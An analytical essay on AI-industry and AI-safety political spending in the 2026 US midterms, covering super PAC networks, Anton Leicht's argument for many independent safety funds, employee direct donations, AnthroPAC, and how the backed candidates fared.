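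The second half is disputed. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Both views could be right if AI was one complaint among many, but Thomas's test requires more than that.

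The industry's behaviour is better evidence than the results. Greg Brockman cancelled a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. In October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Llerena and Oshiro write that Leading the Future pulled back in the final weeks because it feared its support would hurt candidates.

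The populists' advertising had little to do with Brockman's withdrawal, which was reported a week before Guardrails announced its first general election ads. However, pressure from tech workers was part of the reason for it, and Curi describes Guardrails as instrumental in organising them. The group may have hurt Leading the Future more by talking to OpenAI's staff than by campaigning to voters in Montana.

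Politicians may not examine any of this closely. Fairshake gained its reputation from a few defeats that it may not have caused, and a record of "11 for 11" is just as easy to remember. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less after the election. That would be a success for groups trying to weaken Leading the Future's threat, even if their ads changed no votes.

### The danger of making AI safety a Democratic cause

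Leading the Future answers its critics by arguing that AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so anyone serious about safety should build a broad coalition. The group has an obvious interest in making its opponents less hostile, but it is right about the votes. Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats, in which case they would need four Republicans, and Trump would still have to sign the bill.

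Attacks can change politicians' behaviour only if politicians know how to avoid them. A Republican who expects Tomorrow Together to attack any Republican in a close race gains nothing by supporting safeguards. That expectation is reasonable, because the group targeted Republicans for a vote that nearly the whole party had cast and that nobody can now take back. The group would have more influence if it promised not to attack any Republican who voted for particular safeguards in 2027.

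About half of Americans told Pew in July that they agreed with neither party on AI. Democrats could win many of them over by claiming the issue, but that risks leading Republican voters who now dislike data centres to see AI rules as something Democrats want.

The populists reply that Republican leaders had already taken a side. The Trump administration supported preemption and faster AI development before either group existed, and Ganapathy saw "zero risk" for Democrats in opposing the heads of big technology companies. Guardrails can also point to Gomez as proof that it targets Democrats too. Losing may also change Republican minds. Hashim expects the defeat to embolden some Republicans to defy Trump, and Sean Spicer advised the party after the election to move towards safeguards. If so, the size of the electoral wave persuaded them, and the populists' ads were a small part of that wave.

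### Whether the stigma could spread

If "AI money" becomes an insult, opponents may also use it against groups that want regulation. The Campaign Legal Center already puts Anthropic in the same "Big AI" category as OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz. An opponent could truthfully tell voters that executives and staff of an AI company had paid for ads supporting one of Public First's candidates, and few voters would distinguish that company from the others. Trump's allies have already begun to attack Anthropic and safety advocates connected to effective altruism, so Republicans could build on those attacks.

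Guardrails says it is fighting attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections, Axios reported in July. On that view, an engineer donating to restrain an employer is nothing like an investor donating to protect a fortune. The distinction is fair for small gifts but harder to apply to someone like Peter Lofgren, the Anthropic employee who gave Public First's super PACs just over $1 million.

Support from teachers and professors gives Guardrails some protection that Public First lacks. Guardrails could add to that protection by naming the donors to its nonprofit and publishing how much of its $11.7 million came from people who work at AI companies.

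## The case for many separate funds and direct donations

In *The Flood*, an essay from July 2026, the commentator Anton Leicht wants donors who care about AI safety to build many independent funds, partly because a network that dominates its side of a debate gives opponents a single target. He thinks that well-spent political money could help the 2028 presidential candidates find ways to talk about AI safety and push a divided Congress to act. But he worries that a great deal of money will soon arrive through very few organisations.

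### The coming wealth of AI company employees

Employees of the leading AI companies own shares, and Leicht expected many of them to become very rich as their companies went public. Many care deeply about AI safety and think the government has handled AI badly, so he expected some to spend their new money on politics.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Schultz and Christenson (2026) reported in *Republicans fret Anthropic IPO will enrich ‘evil’ far-left donors* that each of its seven co-founders would be worth nearly $18 billion. One percent of that is nearly $180 million, more than twice what Leading the Future's super PACs received in the whole election cycle. Employees of newly listed companies usually must wait some months to sell their shares, so most of this money could not have reached the midterms, but it could easily reach the presidential primaries.

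### Why Leicht thinks there are too few organisations

A donor who wants to influence AI policy needs a group with experienced political staff, contacts in Congress and some record of success. Leicht counts only a handful of such groups. He writes that few advocacy nonprofits had credible political operatives in charge when Anthropic looked for a group to fund. A group that receives such a gift gains influence and a track record, which help it raise more money.

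Leicht doesn't blame the existing groups for this. Any organisation has to bet on a strategy, and he thinks theirs is reasonable. They believe waiting will bring a better federal law, and in the meantime they are protecting state laws through an alliance that ranges from labour unions to right-wing populists. But an alliance that broad can't easily change strategy. Leicht was troubled when Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against a Democrat who had proposed trading some state laws for federal safety rules. He fears other politicians with unusual ideas about AI safety will now keep them to themselves.

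The donors disagree with each other too. Some want AI companies to keep their most powerful models in-house, while others think releasing models to the public gradually is the only way to make them safe. Some favour nationalising the companies. With so few groups to choose from, a donor has to fund the one whose policies are closest to their own, and that group then has to find a candidate who more or less supports those policies.

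Candidates are also selective about which donors they will work with. Leicht imagines an unorthodox Republican who would listen to a donor worried about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might be eager to campaign on AI's dangers but refuse to deal with any group tied to an AI company. Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Chow reported, so an AI bill will need support from both parties to become law. Leicht wants each camp to have someone who can explain the case for safety in its own terms.

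### How visible spending attracts opposition

Leicht compares political spending to homeostasis, the process by which a body corrects departures from its normal state. The more a visible group spends, the more its opponents raise to stop it. If Public First endorses a candidate, Leading the Future has a reason to oppose them, because a win would give its rival an ally in Congress and a success to advertise. The two networks therefore end up spending in the same districts. Leicht says many early donors disliked their money going into a fight that mainly enriched campaign consultants.

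Leicht's main example is the New York primary, which Fortune's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) also covered. But he describes the winner as the presumptive nominee from the start, so the race is poor evidence that counter-spending changes results. He also wrote that AI money was scaring candidates away from the subject altogether. That may have been true in July, but by November Democrats and their allies had run advertisements in 136 races about holding technology companies to account, by Tech Oversight's count.

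His claim that opponents can easily attack a closely connected group of safety donors is better supported. A Republican source told Schultz and Christenson that Anthropic's newly rich employees would be like "200 George Soroses", after the financier whom Republicans have long criticised for funding liberal causes. Anthropic's IPO filing also warned investors of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

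But the "200 George Soroses" remark is also a problem for Leicht's remedy, because it was aimed at the donors, whatever organisations they might fund. If Anthropic employees paid for ten separate funds, opponents could call all ten Anthropic's. Transformer's campaign finance tracker already groups committees into "ecosystems" when they share funders. Leicht replies that funds that openly disagree with each other look much less like a coordinated influence campaign. For this to work, the disagreements would have to be real, and donors would sometimes be paying for both sides of an argument.

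### A fund for each political camp

Leicht's slogan is "an AI safety PAC in every backyard". One fund might support strict national security controls on the most powerful models and a free market for everything else. Another might support groups that call for a pause in AI development. Leicht would be most excited by a more technocratic fund, but he cares more that the funds compete, since he thinks nobody yet knows which safety policies are best or how to win support for them.

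He wants future donors to act before they have the money. They could promise to support particular kinds of candidates and committees, as governments sometimes promise to buy a vaccine that doesn't exist yet. A few donors who agree could write down five things they care about and share the list with people who know politics. Meanwhile, established foundations could look for founders, pay for early polling and keep out opportunists attracted by easy money.

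Leicht thinks the hardest part is finding senior political operatives whom Washington already trusts. They may come to support AI safeguards, but they won't take orders from donors on tactics. He thinks this loss of control is worth accepting. He also says new funds must start early, because Washington distrusts groups that spend heavily without a track record. Public First spent $26.4 million on candidates within a year of its launch, which suggests that a year can be enough if the founders are well known.

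The field had already become less concentrated by the election. By Transformer's count, groups outside the Public First network provided roughly 40 percent of the money on the side opposing the industry. But some of these groups backed the same candidates as Public First. Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance, for example, both joined its Democratic arm in supporting Alex Bores. The newcomers that tried something different, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails in its later campaigns, were to the left of Public First, and neither was designed to appeal to Republicans.

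Anthropic has begun trying to reach the 2028 candidates itself. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, quotes the company's aim that "every serious candidate and elected official, in both parties" should understand the technology. Leicht wants outreach across that same range, but a single company can't provide it, because the left-wing populist he describes would refuse to meet with it.

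### Whether one strategy would be stronger

Leicht concedes that the opposite approach is worth taking seriously. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation, and argue that no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child safety groups and public opinion. They think donors should put all their money behind the one coalition that can win, and that those unwilling to do so might as well give it to a charity that distributes mosquito nets.

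A toy example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that each of three strategies has a 30 percent chance of suiting the politics of 2027, and that a strategy that doesn't suit them achieves nothing. Donors can put all their money into one strategy or split it equally among the three. The table gives the expected result as a share of what all the money would achieve if spent on a strategy that works.

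| What extra money does | One strategy | Three strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Each dollar does as much as the last | 30% | 30% |
| The effect grows with the square root of spending | 30% | 52% |
| A strategy needs at least half the money to achieve anything | 30% | 0% |

In the second row, each strategy gets a third of the money and, if it works, has 58 percent of the full effect (the square root of one third). Three such strategies, each with a 30 percent chance of working, have an expected total of 52 percent of the full effect. If the strategies succeed or fail independently, splitting the money also raises the chance that at least one works from 30 to 66 percent.

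People who favour one big coalition are assuming something like the third row, while Leicht is closer to the second. He distinguishes between getting politicians to care about AI safety and getting them elected. Getting them to care takes a message that suits the politician and enough support to make it worth keeping, and he thinks a well-funded group can provide both fairly cheaply. Getting them elected means winning contested races, where each extra dollar does little. On this view, donors should get politicians in every camp to care before paying for expensive races. Leicht adds that safety advocates have themselves argued that money would not save Leading the Future once voters cared enough about AI.

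The crypto industry's results in 2026 partly support Leicht. According to White, Fairshake lost three of the four competitive general election races it entered, which accounted for $58.6 million of the industry's $170 million. But in competitive primaries and runoffs, the industry's super PACs put $30.8 million of their $48.5 million behind winners. Some of those candidates would have won anyway, and a Democratic wave hurt the Republicans whom Fairshake backed in November. Still, the figures suggest Leicht is too pessimistic about primaries, where voters often know little about the candidates.

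Diminishing returns also don't show that donors need separate organisations. Daniel Eth used the same premise to argue for a single counterweight to the industry, and Public First could spread its money over more races. The case for separate funds depends on Leicht's other claim, that some politicians will never work with a network that has Public First's allies and donors. The network's advertising for Republicans doesn't show whether this is true, because a super PAC can advertise for candidates without their permission. It would be stronger evidence for Leicht's claim if Republicans who voted for safeguards in 2027 had taken advice from new conservative groups and avoided Public First.

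### Leicht's warning against a popular movement

Leicht had made a related argument in September 2025. Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, objected to plans for a mass movement that would put pressure on politicians. His objections were mostly practical:

- The right policies change as the technology does, and a movement can't easily drop its old demands. A campaign for a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have been unworkable by 2025.
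- Road safety campaigners can count deaths and change tactics when the number stops falling. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of human extinction in the same way.
- Most people who dislike AI are worried about jobs, inequality or the environment, so these causes would probably take over.
- Politicians treat spontaneous public anger as a sign of what many voters think. They would discount it if they learned that safety funders had organised it.

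Leicht preferred a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for a particular constituency. His model was the youth organisation Encode, which had made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Both essays make the case for several small organisations over one large one.

Leicht's 2025 and 2026 positions are harder to reconcile on funding. In 2025 he warned that money from safety donors would discredit the support it paid for. In 2026 he asked foundations to find founders and seed new organisations across the political spectrum. Discovering a super PAC's donors arguably does less damage, because a super PAC doesn't pretend to be a grassroots movement. But a fund built to sound like conservatives or left-wing populists could be accused of much the same pretence if most of its money came from San Francisco, so it would need to name its donors from the beginning.

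### Direct donations to campaigns

Donors can also give directly to candidates. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* analysed FEC records up to the end of March 2026 and found 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000. The average donor gave over $12,500 in total, which implies about 70 donors. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000.

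The median donation from an Anthropic employee was $3,500, the legal limit for one election. Anthropic's staff gave $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, together about a third of the total.

A campaign can spend direct donations on whatever it needs most, including staff and rallies, while a super PAC has to guess what would help. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that candidates want full campaign accounts first and outside help second, because an outside group may do "something really dumb". Direct donations also buy more television advertising per dollar, because federal law entitles candidates, but not super PACs, to broadcasters' lowest rates in the weeks before an election.

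AI super PACs had spent about $25 million on races by then, roughly 28 times the $880,000 in direct donations. A dollar donated directly would therefore have to do about 28 times as much as a super PAC dollar for the total effects to be equal. A reader commenting on Transformer's article put the figure at roughly 20 and asked whether such a ratio had ever held in a comparable race. Nobody has produced an example, and cheaper advertising and better control are unlikely to make that much difference.

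The comparison understates the role of direct donations, though, because the $25 million came from both sides. The Public First network had spent only $3.6 million on candidates by 10 April, about four times what Anthropic's employees had given directly. Direct donations were therefore a large part of the safety side's effort early in the campaign, before Public First's spending rose sharply.

An individual donor doesn't need to know either ratio. If a dollar in the candidate's account is worth even slightly more than a dollar in a super PAC, the donor should give the candidate the $7,000 maximum first and send anything further to a super PAC. Several of the largest donors gave to both campaigns and super PACs. Jan Leike, for instance, had given campaigns more than $24,000 by the end of March, and gave Public First's super PACs $600,000 over the cycle.

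The legal limit stops direct donations from growing. In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) counted 45 Anthropic employees who had given Bores $254,000 by June. If all 45 had given the $7,000 maximum, he would have received $315,000. Candidates also can't spend half of each maximum donation on the primary, because it is reserved for the general election. *Anthropic*, a page in Transformer's tracker, lists about 30 employees who gave Bores the maximum. He lost the primary, so about $100,000 of their money was no use to him. Matching the $15 million that Jobs and Democracy spent supporting him would have taken nearly 4,300 people giving $3,500 each.

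By mid-October, Anthropic's employees had divided their money as follows, according to the same page. The figure for campaigns covers only the candidates the tracker follows, which is probably why it is lower than the total from May.

| Where the employees' money went | Amount |
|---|---|
| Super PACs | $4.15 million |
| Candidates' own campaigns | $0.78 million |
| AnthroPAC | $0.36 million |

Hundreds of people chose where to send their direct donations without any organisation controlling them, which seems close to what Leicht wants, but they made similar choices. All seven candidates on the tracker's list for Anthropic are Democrats, and Bores, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, a House candidate in Colorado, received 84 percent of the money. The tracker also covers donations to Republicans, such as the $18,500 that Google employees gave to Senator Pete Ricketts, according to Transformer, though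 they too gave most of their money to Democrats. Employees giving as individuals are unlikely to support Republican politicians, so somebody will have to set up funds specifically to reach them.

Direct donations show employees' independence from their employers. Pho and Waldron found that 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000 while their company's president was funding the campaign against him. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told them that such workers have unusual power because their talent is hard to replace.

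### What AnthroPAC buys

Bloomberg Government described AnthroPAC, which is funded by Anthropic's employees, as a way for the company to contribute to lawmakers and preferred candidates. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026) shows that the PAC had raised $403,937 by 14 October and had given $198,250 to 81 candidates by 1 December. Of this, $104,000 went to 43 Republicans and $94,250 to 38 Democrats. The PAC also gave $15,000 each to the House and Senate campaign committees of both parties.

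AnthroPAC gave nothing to Bores or Wiener, the employees' two favourites. Its recipients were mostly sitting members of Congress, including party leaders such as Chuck Schumer and Tom Emmer. It gave $2,500 each to Jon Husted and Tom Barrett, two of the Republicans whom Tomorrow Together attacked for siding with the AI industry.

The average contribution was about $2,450, which is too little to affect an election but can buy the ordinary corporate access that Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* illustrated with an imaginary toilet lobby. AnthroPAC reaches both parties, as Leicht recommends, but it gives no politician a reason to prefer strict rules to weak ones, and Anthropic decides what to ask for in any meetings it gets.

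### Protect Our Future in 2022

Effective altruists had already tried a single large fund. Protect Our Future, a super PAC whose stated purpose was to prevent pandemics, raised and spent about $28 million in the 2022 midterms. Nearly all of it came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the crypto exchange FTX. The fund spent about $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for the House in Oregon and lost the Democratic primary.

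Protect Our Future supported 27 candidates, all in Democratic primaries. After its spending on Flynn, it had an average of about $700,000 for each of the others, many of whom were running in safe seats. Critics noted that a number of them were friendly to cryptocurrency or sat on committees that mattered to the industry, and asked whether the fund was serving its donor's business. The fund denied it. But a politician who receives a million dollars' worth of help from one person has reason to feel indebted to them, whatever their motives. The fund lost its main source of money when FTX collapsed that November.

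This is good evidence for Leicht's view that one large fund is fragile. It is weaker evidence for his theory of counter-spending, because no opposing network had formed to stop Flynn. An unknown candidate with $10 million of outside support was hard to sell to voters. Protect Our Future put more than a third of its money into that losing race. Four years later, Jobs and Democracy put about 80 percent of its independent expenditures into supporting Bores, who was at least an experienced legislator who had passed an AI law.

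### Organising first, or staying out

Some safety advocates think money is the wrong place to start, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out their case. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and political influence unless it allies with groups that have their own power. These groups will organise around jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which McCoy regards as symptoms of the same problem that worries safety advocates, a few unaccountable companies gaining enormous power.

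John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, says advocates should recruit "regular people" to talk to their own communities. Protests so far have been small. In March 2026, a couple of hundred people at most marched on AI companies' offices in San Francisco.

Transformer also reports Leicht's objection that a movement about every AI concern would drop extinction risk as soon as legislators began to bargain. The organisers can answer that dropping it would lose little, because a 2025 poll found that it ranked last among the public's worries about AI. They can also point to the Senate's 99–1 vote in 2025 against stopping states from regulating AI, which came before either super PAC network existed. Leicht agrees that public opposition decided that vote, but thinks it worked because nobody could dismiss it as the product of a funded campaign.

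That vote is the best evidence that safety advocates can win without election spending. But it blocked a bill, and passing one is harder because angry constituents can oppose the same bill without agreeing on what AI companies should have to test.

The nearest thing to a case for abstaining is a suggestion on the Effective Altruism Forum that safety advocates provoked the industry by seeking political influence. Levine replied that the industry's allies attack effective altruism because they expect the attacks to help them win, and would do so anyway. As an example of their bad faith, Levine noted that they attacked Bores for his links to the software company Palantir using money that came partly from Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders. The order of events also supports Levine, because Leading the Future launched three months before Public First, when the safety side had no comparable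 super PAC.

Abstaining could still make sense for some organisations. A research group that advises both parties might lose more from an endorsement than the candidate would gain. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* recommends something close to abstaining. It argues that safety organisations should be formally nonpartisan, make no endorsements except perhaps on AI safety itself, and keep quiet about every other subject. It attributes the polarisation of climate policy partly to activists who took up one unrelated left-wing cause after another. But the essay also calls staying out of politics stupid, because advocates are asking governments to regulate very rich companies.

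That advice is hard to reconcile with how super PACs campaign. Public First's two Texas advertisements took opposite sides on Donald Trump, and a voter who saw both could reasonably doubt that the network cared about only one thing.

These advocates' recorded dispute is over method, and none argues that everyone who wants AI safeguards should stay out of elections. Organising and donating can support each other. Guardrails Alliance began among technology workers and unions, then bought advertisements. The choice between them matters most for people with more time than money. An employee who has already given $7,000 to a candidate can spend a weekend recruiting colleagues, and the law does not limit such volunteering.

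## Whether backing both parties works

Leicht doubts that one organisation can win the trust of every political camp, but the founders of the Public First network built it on the assumption that one can. In November the Democrats it supported won their contested races, while most of the Republicans it supported lost theirs. The network had spent very little on those races, so the results are weaker evidence against the founders' assumption than they appear. Nearly all of its money went to primaries, where every candidate it supported except Alex Bores won.

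### How the network chose candidates

In February 2026 Public First Action announced a questionnaire for people running for the House, the Senate, governor or state attorney general. According to Axios, it asked for their positions on six subjects:

- transparency
- protecting children
- AI's effects on the workforce
- national security risks
- protections for whistleblowers
- how federal and state policymakers should balance the governance of AI

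The group also wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic, so it had a reason to send the questions to people it would never support.

The questionnaire can't have determined which candidate the network backed first. Transformer's *All Activity* (2026), a dated list of FEC filings, shows that the Republican arm, Defending Our Values, reported spending $250,765 for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska on 10 February. The group launched its first advertisement and described the questionnaire to Axios two days later. Spending in Texas and North Carolina began on 19 February, so candidates there had about a week to reply.

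Interviews with candidates probably mattered more. Stewart told Deseret News that before endorsing Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, the group interviewed her about AI legislation, as it would any other candidate. Stewart's own priorities were privacy, protecting children and testing models before release. They came from serving on the House Intelligence Committee, which had approved Project Maven, a programme to bring AI into military intelligence.

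The network also looked for close primaries, where its money might change the result, and passed up easy wins it could have boasted about. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* compared the two sides after the March primaries in Texas and North Carolina. In Texas, Leading the Future's Republican arm had spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, who both won more than half the vote and were never at risk of losing. All three of Public First's Texas candidates went to run-offs.

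Voters could not check how closely the chosen candidates agreed with the network. Transformer found that two of the three Texans, the Democrat Colin Allred and the Republican Alexandra Mealer, had little public record on AI. A network representative replied that both had expressed "strong views" in private.

### Candidates, spending and results

This table leaves out Bores. The amounts come from Transformer's pages on the Republican and Democratic arms, as of 1 December. The AI records come mainly from Axios, Deseret News and The Texas Tribune, and a dash means none of these sources describes an AI record.

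| Candidate | Race | Stage | Independent expenditures | AI record | November result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Texas 35th, House | Primary and run-off | $1.49 million | Wants chip export controls and better security at AI labs | Lost |
| Celeste Maloy (R) | Utah 3rd, House | Primary | $998,739 | Go-between for Utah and the White House on AI rules | Won (inferred) |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd, House | Primary | $959,908 | – | Lost |
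| Alexandra Mealer (R) | Texas 9th, House | Primary and run-off | $904,612, plus $98,042 against Briscoe Cain | Wants uniform national rules and supports Trump's framework | Lost |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th, House | Probably primary | $857,426, plus $740,265 against Daniel Franzese | – | Lost |
| Kevin Hern (R) | Oklahoma | Primary | $808,341 | – | Won (inferred) |
| John Cowan (R) | Georgia | Primary | $758,576 | – | Won (inferred) |
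| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska, Senate | Primary | $262,625 | Wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4th, House | Primary | $1.62 million | – | Won (inferred) |
| Brian Poindexter (D) | Ohio 7th, House | Primary | $570,204 | – | Won |
| Colin Allred (D) | Texas 33rd, House | Primary and run-off | $399,676 | Wants a federal framework that leaves state laws in force | Won (inferred) |
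| Bob Brooks (D) | Pennsylvania 7th, House | Primary | $263,250 | – | Won |
| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th, House | General election | $599,445 against Gabe Evans | Campaigned for AI regulation | Won |
| Scott Wiener (D) | California 11th, House | – | None | Wrote California's SB 53 | Won |

The table includes Wiener because reviews of the election list him among the network's candidates. The network's only known help to him was its donation to Abundant Future, which ran ads against his rival Saikat Chakrabarti.

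Cain was Mealer's opponent in the run-off, and Franzese was probably Singer's rival for the Republican nomination. The network's filings name 16 candidates, including Bores, but cover only 14 races, which is consistent with both of the Republicans it opposed running against Republicans it supported.

Excluding Bores, the network spent $7.9 million in Republican contests and $3.5 million supporting Democrats. Including Bores, about 70 percent of its money helped Democrats. Republicans who suspect that Public First is a Democratic group and Democrats who suspect that it is a Republican one can therefore both cite the same filings.

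Only the money against Evans clearly went to a general election, and it was about 2 percent of the network's total. If Singer's support also came after the primary, the general-election share would still be under 6 percent.

### Why one review counts five wins and another ten

Gage's post-election review names nine of the network's general election candidates. All four Democrats (Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener) won, but Ricketts was the only one of the five Republicans to win. Gage concludes that the bet on Republicans who share the populist right's worries about large technology companies "did not pay off this year". Bloomberg counted 10 wins among the 17 candidates the network backed.

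Most of the difference comes from candidates whose main obstacle was the primary. Gage's list doesn't include Foushee, Allred, Maloy, Hern or Cowan, who all won their nominations for seats that normally elect members of their party. The table marks their results as inferred because, if all five won in November, they and Gage's five winners make exactly ten.

The losses are harder to match to Bloomberg's total, which implies seven. Bores and the four defeated Republicans make five. The other two may be Cain and Franzese, who appear in the filings but whom the network opposed, or two politicians the network helped in some other way.

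Separating safe seats from contested ones makes the party difference clearer:

| | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Seats contested in November | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Seats safe for the candidate's party | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lost the primary | Bores | None |
| All candidates | 6 of 7 | 4 of 8 |

Counting Wiener's seat as safe barely changes the Democrats' record, since San Francisco was going to elect a Democrat. But six of Bloomberg's ten wins were in safe seats.

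The results of Fairshake, the crypto network, show how much safe seats can raise a win rate. Fairshake claimed to have supported the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Public First won four of its eight contested general election races, close to Fairshake's rate in competitive contests. Its overall win rate was much lower than Fairshake's, mainly because it had supported far fewer certain winners.

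### Primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The primaries are the best evidence that the network's money may have changed who went to Congress. In Texas, De La Cruz, Mealer and Allred all won with the network's support. The Texas Tribune put the network's first-round spending at almost $480,000 for De La Cruz, about $234,000 for Mealer and close to $150,000 for Allred. The final totals imply that it spent about $1.9 million more on the run-offs in May, over twice as much as in the first round.

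Run-offs attract few voters and less news coverage than the first round, so advertising is more likely to affect the result. But neither the filings nor the results show what would have happened without the network's help. The wins also don't show that the network could beat Leading the Future, because the two stayed out of each other's Texas races. By the end of March, the industry's Republican arm had reported spending in four other Texas districts, and it accounted for more than three-quarters of AI super PAC money in the state's congressional contests.

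In North Carolina, the Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, spent $1.62 million on Foushee, a sitting congresswoman. It reported all of this spending from 19 to 23 February, within two weeks of the primary. Transformer wrote that Foushee "eked out" a win over a challenger from the party's left. The network's advertising is more likely to have decided this race than any other, because a small change in the vote would have reversed the result.

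The table includes no Illinois candidates because Jobs and Democracy withdrew its reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr. Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, backed Jackson and Melissa Bean there. Bean won, but Jackson lost. He was the only candidate the industry network had supported by early July who was defeated.

### Maloy and Ricketts

Maloy is the network's best example of a Republican with a real interest in AI policy. In early 2026 the Trump administration blocked a Utah attempt to require risk disclosures for new AI models. Deseret News reports that Maloy then acted as a go-between for the state's legislators and the White House and helped explain Utah's approach. That ability makes her useful to a group that wants Republican support for state laws.

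But Maloy had also been Stewart's chief legal counsel and won his old seat in 2023. Stewart runs Defending Our Values, which spent nearly $880,000 on Maloy in a single week in June. He said the endorsement followed the usual interview. Only De La Cruz received more of the Republican arm's money, and outsiders cannot tell whether Maloy's record, her long working relationship with Stewart, or both explain why she received so much.

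Maloy's opponent, the former state legislator Phil Lyman, made the advertising an issue. He argued that she should have mentioned the super PAC when she spoke in favour of AI data centres in a debate, and treated its support as proof that she was helping Anthropic to shape its own regulation. Maloy still won the primary, so AI money evidently wasn't a big enough liability to defeat a sitting Republican, at least in Utah.

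Ricketts is the only Republican backed by the network to win a contested race in November, and the network contributed little to his victory. Defending Our Values spent its $262,625 around the primary. In the general election, Fairshake spent $13.5 million, about 51 times that amount, against Ricketts's opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. Ricketts won 50.3 percent to 43.7 percent, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

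Ricketts sits on the Senate Banking Committee, which matters to the crypto industry, and he has more reason to be grateful to Fairshake than to Public First. But the network's early support could still have been useful if it helped start a conversation about AI policy. The support came nine months before the election, when few people expected a close race, and $262,625 is a modest amount to spend on getting a senator's attention.

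### What a Democratic wave does to the comparison

Democrats took both chambers of Congress and, for the first time in 20 years, a majority of governorships. *Final Thoughts on Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation* (vanden Heuvel, 2026) points out that they also won at least five of the six Senate seats that the Cook Political Report had rated toss-ups. Her magazine, The Nation, is on the left, but the scale of the Republican defeat isn't in dispute.

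If a network backed both Democrats and Republicans in a year like that, its Democrats would do better even if its money had no effect. Suppose each of its three Democrats in contested seats had an 80 percent chance of winning without help, and each of its five Republicans had a 25 percent chance. The table compares this case with one in which the network's support added five percentage points to every candidate's chances. It assumes that the races are independent.

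| Result | Support had no effect | Support added 5 points to each chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three Democrats win | 51% | 61% |
| Exactly one of five Republicans wins | 40% | 36% |
| Both | 20% | 22% |

The probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why the actual results are weak evidence of whether the support worked. Those results would be almost equally likely either way. The network also spent almost nothing on these candidates after their primaries, so there was little general election support to test.

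Republican legislators had redrawn the Texas 9th and 35th before the election to help their party, and White notes that Alabama's 2nd had also become more Republican. A group whose candidate wins the primary in such a district expects that candidate to win the seat. In an ordinary year, Mealer, De La Cruz and Marques would probably have won, giving the network's Republicans four of their five contested races.

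Florida's 25th district is the clearest example of party mattering more than AI. Leading the Future spent $259,574 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent more than three times as much on the Republican, Singer. Moskowitz won by five points. Anyone who voted based on AI safeguards and knew who had paid for the advertising should have preferred Singer, but the district followed the national swing towards Democrats.

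A fund that backs both parties should expect to lose on one side in any wave year, but it will have allies in the majority whichever party wins. Public First came out of 2026 with at least four, and perhaps six, Democratic allies in a Democratic House, so the hedge worked. It was expensive, though, because about $5 million of the $7.9 million the network spent in Republican contests went towards nominating four people who then lost.

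### The Republican votes a law would need

The main argument for accepting such losses is that a lasting law needs votes from both parties. A law that only one party wanted would be easier to repeal when the other returned to power. Gage summarises the network's belief as "both parties have to own the issue", and Stewart told Deseret News that regulating AI was "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan".

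An AI bill would need votes from four Republican senators if Democrats hold 56 seats. Besides Ricketts, Public First Action has publicly supported three Republican senators who will sit in the new Congress: Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida. Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that the group's July campaign featured all three, along with Representative Byron Donalds of Florida. Citation Needed's *Elections* shows that Cotton and Moody won in November, in seats rated solid and likely Republican. Hawley was not up for election.

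This makes four sympathetic Republican senators, exactly the number needed. If each independently had an even chance of voting for a particular bill, all four would support it only about 6 percent of the time. With eight such senators, the chance of getting at least four votes would be about 64 percent. The case for courting Republicans therefore gets stronger after a Democratic wave, because Democrats can then supply most of the votes but are still a few short.

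The same arithmetic is a reason to doubt how the network used its Republican super PAC. At least three-quarters of the super PAC's money went to House races, but a House bill needs only a simple majority, which Democrats now have. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the effect on policy would depend on which party held the House and which committees the new members joined. Even if the new Republican candidates had won, they would have had little power over AI legislation in a Democratic House.

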